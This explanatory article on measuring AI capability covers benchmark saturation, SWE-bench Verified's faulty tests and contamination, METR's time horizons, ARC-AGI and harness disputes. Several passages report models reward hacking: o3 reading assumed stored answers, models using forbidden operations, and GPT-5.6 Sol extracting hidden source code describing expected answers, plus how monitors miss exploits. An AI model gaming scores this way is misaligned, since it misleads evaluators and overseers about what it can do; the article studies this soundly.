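Sometimes only mathematical analysis can tell a real solution from an exploit. In one AlphaEvolve problem, the goal was to find a set of *N* numbers with few different sums and few different products modulo a prime. In the known constructions, the larger of these two counts is about *N*<sup>3/2</sup>. For primes near a billion, where *N* is about 31,600, AlphaEvolve found sets with a slightly smaller count. The sets were valid, and they seemed to show a slower rate of growth. But the researchers concluded that the advantage would disappear for very large *N*. It depended on log log *N*, which is 2.3 at this size and doubles only when *N* has 47 digits, too large for any computer to test.

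Inspection can miss exploits too. METR read the runs with unusually high scores, but this does not work when a legitimate solution can also get the maximum score, so METR also had a language model flag suspicious runs. When METR tried both methods on the same runs of another model, checking high scores found three exploits and the language model found four, but only two were the same. People also had to read every flagged run, because most were not exploits.

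### What happens after a repair

Charles Ofria needed several attempts to stop one exploit. He was studying small self-copying programs and wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it was faster than its parent. The programs eventually sped up anyway. They had evolved to recognise the test's inputs, which were always the same, and to stop copying themselves when they saw them. Ofria varied the inputs, but some programs then evolved to do the speed-boosting tasks only part of the time, so they could pass the test by luck. He finally stopped the exploit by tracking how fast each line of descent copied itself in the main environment and removing any program that outpaced its ancestors.

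William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. His search put all the atoms in the same place. The physicists corrected their model, but the next result broke another law of physics, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

Repairs can still be very effective. Thaman removed shortcuts from the test environment, for example by taking away files the models did not need. The exploit rate fell by 87.7%, from about 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models solved as many tasks as before. Adding tests was less reliable in SpecBench. When Zhao and colleagues let the agents see tests that combined several features, the gap fell from 35 percentage points to 9 for the database task but grew by 25 points for the compiler task.

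An alternative during training is to penalise the model whenever a monitor catches an exploit. METR recommends repairing the scoring program instead, because training with a penalty also rewards exploits that the monitor misses.

### When an impossible result is correct

Researchers can also reject a valid solution because it looks too good. Babak Hodjat tested an evolutionary system on a multiplexer, which uses a few address signals to decide which of several inputs to pass on. The system evolved solutions with fewer rules than the task seemed to require. His team assumed the scoring was faulty and tested every possible case to find the error. This was feasible because multiplexers can have few cases; one with three address signals and eight inputs, for example, has only 2<sup>11</sup>, or 2,048. The solutions passed every case because the software evaluated the rules in a fixed order, and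 that order supplied conditions the rules left out. The solutions were valid, though they would probably fail in software that used a different order.

AlphaEvolve exposed a mistake by Georgiev and colleagues. They believed they knew exactly which pairs of numbers make a certain inequality about polynomials true, and asked AlphaEvolve for polynomials that would rule out all the other pairs. It failed to rule out some of them. The polynomials it did find suggested that the researchers were wrong, rather than that the search was too weak. They had overlooked one of their own conditions, that the roots of each polynomial must add up to zero. They proposed two corrected inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

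### Disputed cases

Some solutions obey every stated rule but are not what the person who wrote the rules wanted. Gagné and colleagues evolved a system of lenses that was twice as good as designs that an earlier paper had identified as probably optimal, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. A camera maker would consider this an exploit of a specification that lacked a thickness limit, but for someone who wants to know whether the earlier designs were the best the specification allowed, it is a valid counterexample.

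A 1997 student competition is harder to judge. The programs played five-in-a-row on an infinitely large board. One evolved player won many games by making a move extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a loss. The move was legal, and the other students' programs were at fault for crashing, but these wins are not evidence of which program was better at five-in-a-row.

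With language models, evaluators sometimes cannot even tell whether an exploit took place. In one programming task, o3 often assumed wrongly that the answers were stored somewhere and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as reward hacking but acknowledged that it might not be cheating. In another task, models used operations that the instructions had forbidden, often with very high scores. METR left that task out because it could not tell whether the models had broken the rule on purpose or forgotten it. Another evaluator could have made both decisions differently and reported a different exploit rate from the same runs.

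## How have benchmarks been made harder, and how long did each last?

An automatic curriculum adjusts its tasks to one system during training. To compare different systems, researchers need a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with the same scoring rule for every system. As models improve, the benchmark becomes too easy for the best of them, which researchers call saturation, and someone has to write a harder one.

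### Why high scores are hard to compare

Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, and one model gets 95% right and another 97%. Chance affects both scores, because other questions of the same kind would have given slightly different results. A score *p* on *n* questions has a standard error of

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The standard error is 0.97 percentage points for the first model and 0.76 for the second, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.97² + 0.76²) = 1.24 points. The 2-point gap is therefore only about 1.6 standard errors. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in nine. Separating 95% from 97% by the usual statistical standard would take about 740 questions, and separating 95% from 96% would take about 3,300.

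The calculation treats the two models' mistakes as unrelated. If the better model correctly answered every question the other did and ten more, a question-by-question comparison would be far more convincing, but leaderboards usually publish only the totals.

Wrong answer keys further lower the highest score a model can reach without cheating. MMLU, a multiple-choice test from 2020, covers subjects from history to genetics. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%, as Timothy Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. GPT-3 scored 43.9% when the test came out, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. At the same error rate, a 500-question test would have about 32 faulty questions. The model that scored 95% got only 25 wrong, so its score would be suspicious.

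### How common is saturation?

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines 60 text-based benchmarks for language models. It calls a benchmark saturated if its scores no longer reliably separate the top models and those models are close to the highest score anyone can expect. It calls a benchmark stagnant if the top models are bunched together well below that score, since better models may spread the scores out again.

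To measure this, they compare the best score *s*<sub>1</sub> with the fifth best, *s*<sub>5</sub>:

saturation index = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (*s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>5</sub>) / standard error of the difference

An index near 1 means the gap is small compared with the noise. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which indicates high or very high saturation.

That count depends heavily on how the index treats the number of questions. To keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of that number in the standard error, so a test with 500 questions counts as if it had 22. With scores of 97% and 95%, the index is then 0.89, which they class as high. With all 500 questions it would be 0.07, which they class as low. They found that this choice hardly affects the ranking of the benchmarks (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks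 stay in the same class out of five. The index also uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so it can't distinguish saturation from stagnation.

Among benchmarks released in the past two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but the difference was not statistically significant. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the saturation formula uses the standard error, which shrinks as the number of questions grows. Benchmarks with open-ended questions lasted no longer than multiple-choice ones. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that keeping test questions private does not prevent saturation, though only four of their benchmarks were private. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

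### Two ladders

The table follows the main benchmarks in mathematics and software, from easier to harder.

| Benchmark | Released | Early best score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: school word problems | October 2021 | About 55% | 92% (March 2023) |
| MATH: competition problems | March 2021 | 6.9% | 95% on a sample of 500 (September 2024) |
| FrontierMath: research-level problems | November 2024 | Under 2% | 40% on the main set (December 2025) |
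| HumanEval: single functions | July 2021 | 29% | 90% (May 2024) |
| SWE-bench: faults in real projects | October 2023 | 2% | Largely replaced by SWE-bench Verified |
| SWE-bench Verified: a checked selection | August 2024 | 33% | 80.9% (February 2026) |
| FrontierCode 2.0: changes fit to merge | October 2026 | 49.1% (November 2026) | |

Models took 17 months to reach 90% on GSM8K and three and a half years on MATH. Epoch AI then commissioned mathematicians to write new, unpublished problems for FrontierMath. Many would take a specialist hours or days to solve. Each has a definite answer that a program can check, so a model can earn full marks without proving anything. Models have kept improving since the score in the table was recorded. According to Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra holds the record on Epoch AI's mathematics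 index, which combines several benchmarks, but Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead of it on the software index.

The next step in mathematics was FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of problems that mathematicians had not solved. A model cannot have memorised a solution that nobody has found, but a problem thought to be open may already have a published solution that went unnoticed, as with the ten Erdős problems whose solutions GPT-5 found in the literature. A score of, say, 10% is difficult to interpret because nobody knows in advance how hard an open problem is.

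The software benchmark HumanEval gives the model a description of a short function to write. SWE-bench instead gives it a whole project and a report of a fault that the project's developers later fixed. The model has to change the code without seeing the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass after the repair, and others check that nothing else has broken. The 2,294 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. More than half are from Django and SymPy, according to the counts in Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026).

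Some of these tests rejected correct repairs, so OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks and selected 500 of them for SWE-bench Verified.

### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, its own selection of tasks. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the company examined 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of them had serious faults. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features outside the task. One task described a single bug, but its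 tests covered three.

These percentages correspond to about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84%, only 3 points above the record at the time. Flaws in the tests may therefore have caused more of the slowdown than the models' limitations did.

The other reason was contamination, meaning that a model has seen test questions or answers in its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option called `edit_only` that the task didn't mention, but the model's reasoning included details of the option from later versions of Django. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question a model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the tasks. All three reproduced some of the original fixes or task descriptions, and in one case Google's model did so given only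 the task's ID number. This shows that the models had seen some of the material, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points it added to their scores.

OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, in which it found fewer and milder cases of contamination. Epoch AI still lists the older benchmark on its *SWE-bench Verified* page but labels it "flawed".

Cognition, which makes coding agents, launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026 to assess whether a project's maintainer would accept a code change, a higher standard than passing tests. Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest in the comparison Anthropic published with the model in November.

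### Different kinds of difficulty

A model can score worse on a new benchmark for quite different reasons, depending on what its makers changed.

| Change | Example | What a low score may reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Harder content | FrontierMath | Missing knowledge or weak reasoning |
| Longer tasks | Software jobs that take a person days | Small mistakes that accumulate |
| Hidden or fresh questions | OpenAI's GDPval, whose tasks experts write privately | Earlier scores that depended on memory |
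| Less instruction | A fault report instead of a function's description | Failure to work out what the user needs |
| Stricter grading | FrontierCode 2.0 | Code that runs but is hard to maintain |
| Unsolved problems | FrontierMath: Open Problems | A problem that may be beyond any known method |

Adding steps can make a task much harder even if every step is easy. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, and cannot repair its mistakes, finishes 90% of tasks with 10 steps but only 37% of tasks with 100. Longer tasks therefore partly test reliability and whether a model notices its own errors.

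Giving a model less instruction can show whether it understands what a user needs. But the test maker also risks withholding information that nobody could work out, as happened in the `get_annotation` task.

Even the best models can fall short under stricter grading. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the organisation expects of its employees, although two had the highest scores on its general index.

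### METR's time horizon

Scores on different benchmarks have no common unit, so they cannot show how much harder FrontierMath is than MATH. METR instead measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model is predicted to complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure:

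1. Pay specialists to do most of the tasks, and average the times of those who succeed. Estimate the times for the remaining tasks.
2. Run the model six times on each task, and check the runs for exploits.
3. Fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a formula for the horizon at any success rate. Turned around, it gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*:

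*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and β is 1, the model should complete 67% of one-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)<sup>1/β</sup>, or 30 minutes, so the horizon depends heavily on the required reliability.

The horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, and models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Among tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model has a 50% chance on every two-hour task.

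GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of about 4 minutes. OpenAI's o1 reached about 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 about 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours in February 2026. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates that the time horizon has doubled every seven months since 2019, possibly speeding up to every four months in 2024.

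### Where the time horizon stops working

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs both tasks that the model solves and tasks that it fails. When a model solves almost everything, there are too few failures to constrain the long end of the curve. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Timothy Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. Since May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

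The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes 228 tasks, 31 of which take eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. Timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, and few experienced programmers can take a month off to do it.

Exploits also make time-horizon estimates uncertain. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted runs with cheating.

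Early in 2026, a METR staff member doubted, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, that colleagues could write suitable new tasks fast enough to keep up with the models that year. METR published a new set in November, and its report, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. The new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, but its staff found none of them useful.

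A program could score the answers to nearly all the earlier tasks. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that such tasks are too artificial for us to learn much from them about real work, and that METR timed too few people, drawn from too narrow a group. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's horizons with data from inside AI companies. Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about 4 hours on METR's tasks, and extrapolations for later models reached 30 to 40 hours. On real work, models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, a figure Naam had adjusted upwards.

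These times are not directly comparable because METR's testers are new to each task, whereas a company's engineers already know the code and might finish the same job up to ten times faster. Familiarity can explain only part of the total gap, which Naam puts at 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google. But his comparison uses horizons that were extrapolated from a general capability index rather than measured by METR. It casts more doubt on applying the horizon to ordinary work than on the rise METR measured on its own tasks.

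### Should a new test start near zero?

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) recommends launching a benchmark when the leading models score between 0.1% and 10%, so that it stays useful for longer. It also reports a more extreme suggestion from Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, to write questions so hard that models could become three times better and still score zero.

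Such a test would be useless at first, because a question that every model fails is as uninformative as one that every model solves. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) treats a question as most useful for distinguishing models when its difficulty is close to their ability, and less useful as it gets easier or harder. On a test of 500 questions, a score of 0.1% would be half a question. A low starting score also does not guarantee that a benchmark will stay useful for long. MMLU started at 44% and remained useful for about four years, while FrontierMath went from under 2% to 40% in 13 months. A mixture of difficulties, such as METR uses, gives useful results at once and still leaves room for improvement.

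Test makers often choose questions because current models fail them, which can make later progress look faster than it is. Humanity's Last Exam, a successor to MMLU, filtered its questions this way. The best score on the exam rose from 13.4% at its release in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026.

Chance alone can produce part of such a rise. Suppose a model always solves 100 tasks, never solves another 100, and solves each of a third 100 half the time, roughly as GPT-5 did near its horizon. A test maker gives the model one attempt at each task and keeps the ones it fails, which are the 100 it never solves and about 50 of the uncertain ones. The model's score on the new test is zero by construction, but on a second attempt it would solve about 25 of the 150, or 17%, without having improved.

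Building a benchmark from questions that models fail also selects for broken questions. OpenAI found faulty tests or descriptions in 59% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 often failed, although those faulty tasks make up only 16% of the benchmark. A new benchmark built from o3's failures would therefore consist mostly of faulty tasks.

The objection is therefore a strong reason not to treat the first few points above zero as progress. It is weaker against a rise to 80% or 90%, which luck on a second attempt could not produce in this example. It also matters little when researchers compare two later models that were not used to choose the questions. Test makers can reduce the distortion by giving each model several attempts before selecting a question, and by having experts solve the remaining questions.

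## What happened as the ARC-AGI tests were made harder?

The benchmarks described so far became harder mainly by requiring more knowledge or longer work. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet took a different approach with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles that ordinary people can solve without training. It was later called ARC-AGI, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop founded, has since released a second version with harder puzzles and a third that uses small computer games.

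| Version | Task | What the design was meant to block | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Work out a rule from example grids | Memorised answers | About 20% (2020) | 87.5% (December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | The same, with more complex rules | Success that depends on simple rules | 24% (November 2025) | 91.25% (December 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Learn a game without instructions | Training on lookalike puzzles, and blind trial and error | Under 1% (March 2026) | 99.9% (September 2026) |

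### Intelligence as efficient learning

In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, rather than by how skilled it already is. With enough practice or data, a system can become very good at one task and still be slow to learn another. AlphaZero, for example, became skilled at chess by playing a huge number of games against itself, and that skill is little evidence of how fast it could learn an unfamiliar game. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) accordingly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

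A test of this ability needs tasks that are new to everyone and don't favour people or programs with more knowledge. Each ARC puzzle therefore has its own rule. The puzzles assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea of an object, simple counting, and the difference between inside and outside. Children usually have this knowledge before the age of four, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026).

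A puzzle typically shows three pairs of coloured grids, each up to 30 by 30 cells. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The test taker gets a new grid and has two attempts to produce the correct result. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) gives examples of rules, such as letting objects fall as if under gravity or removing everything except the largest structure.

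In a puzzle with the second of these rules, the largest shape might be blue in the first two pairs, so "keep the blue shape" would also explain them. If the largest shape in the third pair is red, only the correct rule fits all three pairs. A person sees this in seconds, but a system that usually learns from thousands of examples has only three.

### The first version

The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, scored about 20% with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. The language model GPT-3 scored 0%, and four years later the much larger GPT-4o scored 5%. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

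Two methods then raised the scores quickly. The first was test-time training, in which a model trains further on the examples in each puzzle before it answers. ARC Prize (2024) reports that teams using it helped raise the best competition score from 33% to 55.5% during 2024.

The second was long reasoning before an answer. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Each puzzle cost about $26 with six attempts and $4,560 with 1,024, compared with about $5 for a person. Chollet suggested that o3 searches through many possible chains of reasoning and chooses among them with some kind of evaluator, but he called this speculation. OpenAI had trained the tested model on three quarters of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training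 for comparison. The o3 that OpenAI released the following April was a different model.

### The second version and the refinement loop

ARC-AGI-2 kept the format but made the rules more complex. A puzzle might require the test taker to apply several rules in sequence, or to infer the meaning of a symbol from the examples. The average time a person needs rose from about 30 seconds to 300.

Longer rules are also much harder to find by trying every possible program, a method that Chollet estimated could have solved up to half of the first version's tasks. With 100 basic operations, there are 10,000 two-step programs but 10 billion five-step ones.

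ARC Prize (2025) called 2025 the year of the "refinement loop", which is essentially AlphaEvolve's loop applied to a single puzzle. The system scores candidate programs, which may be in Python or plain English, on the example grids. When a program reproduces every example, the system applies it to the new grid. The loop has the usual weakness that a program can get full marks with the wrong rule. If the correct rule is to keep the largest shape, and that shape is blue in every example, a program that keeps the blue shape would also get full marks.

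The start-up Poetiq used such a loop to raise Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. The winner of the 2025 competition, which strictly limited computing, scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that by July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90% on both versions at a negligible cost per puzzle. In the 2026 competition, four teams passed 85%, the threshold for the grand prize. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25% with open-source AI and no internet access, according to the press release *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026).

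Very small, specialised systems can do well too. Cognizant trained a model with 75 million parameters only on ARC data, and it solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. Training and testing took just over four hours on one chip. The same model solved about 17% of ARC-AGI-2. A model like this can't write a letter or fix a program, so a high score on ARC-AGI-1 can reflect a narrow skill, which Chollet wanted to avoid measuring.

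Large models may also have been trained on puzzles similar to ARC's. A developer can have a model generate such puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the correct solutions, millions of times over. Chollet and colleagues suspect that something like this has happened, by accident or on purpose. Their prompt gave Gemini 3 only grids of numbers and never mentioned ARC or colours, yet the model's reasoning called 3 green and 6 magenta, as ARC does. This is good evidence that the model's training included ARC data, but Chollet and colleagues say they cannot measure how much that data raised its score.

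### Games without instructions

For the third version, the foundation set up a small game studio, which built 135 games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can use up to five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. In the game cd82, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to discover that the goal is to recreate a pattern shown in the top left corner, and that the container must face the right way before it is dipped.

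Each game has several levels, and the first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial. Later levels combine what the player has learned. To rule out lucky wins, the studio had programs press keys at random for up to a million steps and checked that they beat none of the levels after the first. Only 25 games are public, and the 110 private ones were made different so that practice on the public games helps less.

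The score depends on the number of actions. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the system takes *a*, its score for that level is

min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. If the baseline is 20 actions on every level, a system that needs 20 on the first level and 40 on the second, and never finishes the third, gets (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25)/15, or 10%. A system can therefore make some real progress and still get a low score. A model that finished every game with 3.6 times the human number of actions would score about 7.8%, which Alberto takes to mean that a model solved fewer than one game in ten.

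### Where the human baseline comes from

The foundation tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. The baseline for each level was the median number of actions among the players who completed it.

At launch the baseline was stricter. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* says it was set by the second-best of the ten players. If the second-best player needed 20 actions and the middle one 30, a system that took 30 would score 44% under the old baseline and 100% under the new one.

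The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that each game was solved by at least one person, not that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI estimates from the published game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. Testers earned $5 for each game they finished, with no bonus for using few actions, so some may have had little reason to limit their actions.

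### From under 1% to 30%

In March 2026, the best models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. That spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 of these two models' recorded games and finds three common failures.

Most often, a model noticed what a key did but never turned this into a plan. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had found the rotating key and the dipping key by its sixth move, but it still scored 0%. Models also mistook new games for old ones. For example, GPT-5.5 played a game about combining keys as if it were Breakout.

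The third failure was winning a level while misunderstanding the game. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions on the mistaken theory that clicking teleported its character. The second level required it to push objects and match shapes, but it kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%.

### The dispute over the harness

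OpenAI was puzzled that a model that could solve open mathematical problems did so badly at simple games, so it examined the harness and found two causes. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the model could see at most the last 42 grids.

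OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the reasoning between actions, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports the claim that this put Sol ahead of Opus 5. However, Opus 5's 30.2% is an official score, which comes from the harder private games. With the original harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games but 7.8% on the private ones. The experiment shows that the settings affect scores, but not which model is better.

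OpenAI argues that it trains and sells its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so a harness that deletes the reasoning tests something its customers don't use. ARC Prize wanted the same minimal harness for every company, so that comparisons would be fair and scores wouldn't reflect the ingenuity of the people who built the harness. For example, a harness built at Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the model still scored 0% on another.

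The Duke example is a strong argument against harnesses designed for particular games, but a weaker one against the settings OpenAI changed, which contain no information about the games. Human testers also remembered their own thoughts from one move to the next. Chollet largely accepted this in a reply quoted by The Decoder. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings that any customer can use, if testers report the settings and the cost.

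ARC Prize now publishes two scores, one from each of two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The other, called the Provider Adapter, uses the model provider's own features for keeping reasoning and summarising long conversations.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
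| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The other figures come from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the results the foundation released on 4 December.

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra with each harness at six levels of reasoning effort, and the table shows the best result for each harness. With the adapter, reasoning effort hardly affected the score, which stayed between 96.7% and 99.9%. With the standard harness, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. Astra scored far higher with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none" than with the standard harness at maximum effort.

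Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the comparable scores are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. That is still an eightfold rise between models OpenAI released within a few months of each other, so the harness cannot explain all of the progress.

### What Astra did that nobody had planned

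With the standard harness, Astra's notes were its main memory, and it developed a shorthand for them without being given one. In one game it had to adjust several coloured mechanisms in the right order, and it wrote the plan as `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`, where 8 and 10 are colours. In another, `P=(24,20), empty, facing west` recorded the player's position, what it was carrying and which way it faced. Other models had written similar notes, but ARC Prize found Astra's unusually precise and dense.

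A separate test used a harness called PRO-LONG, which let Astra write and run code. Astra built a new set of tools for each game. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it started with a program for finding routes. It then added programs for combat and for predicting where the patrols would go, and a script that compared its predictions with what happened. That script could have caught the kind of error that made Opus 4.7 fail at ka59, where it kept a wrong theory because the theory had worked once. ARC Prize does not compare these results with human scores, because its human testers had no computer or notepad.

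The designers were most surprised by how few actions Astra used. They had predicted that even an AI system able to finish the games would need far more exploration than a person. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize says the prediction still holds for programs that search by brute force. Leading models, however, tend either to miss how a game works or, once they have worked it out, to play it about as efficiently as people.

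The measure counts only actions, which favours a system like Astra that can reason at length before each move without losing points. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its testers about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses. In Chollet's terms, Astra learned from less experience than people needed, but at a much higher price. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that efficiency could also include time or computing, and that counting only actions was a deliberate choice.

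### What ARC Prize says the result does not show

In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI announces that the model "saturates" the benchmark. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. The games have a narrow format, fixed goals and rules that always work the same way, so they leave out much of the complexity of real situations. Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW.

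In 2024, Chollet proposed a different criterion, which is that AGI will have arrived when it is impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones. Such tasks may be hard for most people too. If so, a low AI score would no longer be evidence of the gap between people and machines that the first three versions were built to measure.

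## Does training create new solutions or select ones the model already had?

A base model is a language model before reinforcement learning. If the trained model solves a problem that the base model gets wrong, training may have added an ability, or it may have made common a solution that the base model produced only once in a thousand attempts. One attempt by each model cannot distinguish these cases, so researchers give both models many attempts.

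### One success in eleven attempts

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If a model makes *n* attempts at a problem and *c* of them are correct, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct attempt.

The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki wrote a problem for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved it in one of 11 attempts. He called the solution "very nice, clean, and almost human", according to The News International's *AI cracks two-decade-old math problem, shocks mathematician*. With 11 attempts (*n*) and one success (*c*), the formula estimates the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts as *k*/11, which is 9% for one attempt and 45% for five.

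Both figures are rough, because a true success rate anywhere between about 0.2% and 41% would fit one success in 11. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the organisation ran the model ten extra times on all 48 problems in the tier. This problem drew attention because one of those runs solved it, so the 9% is more likely to be too high than too low.

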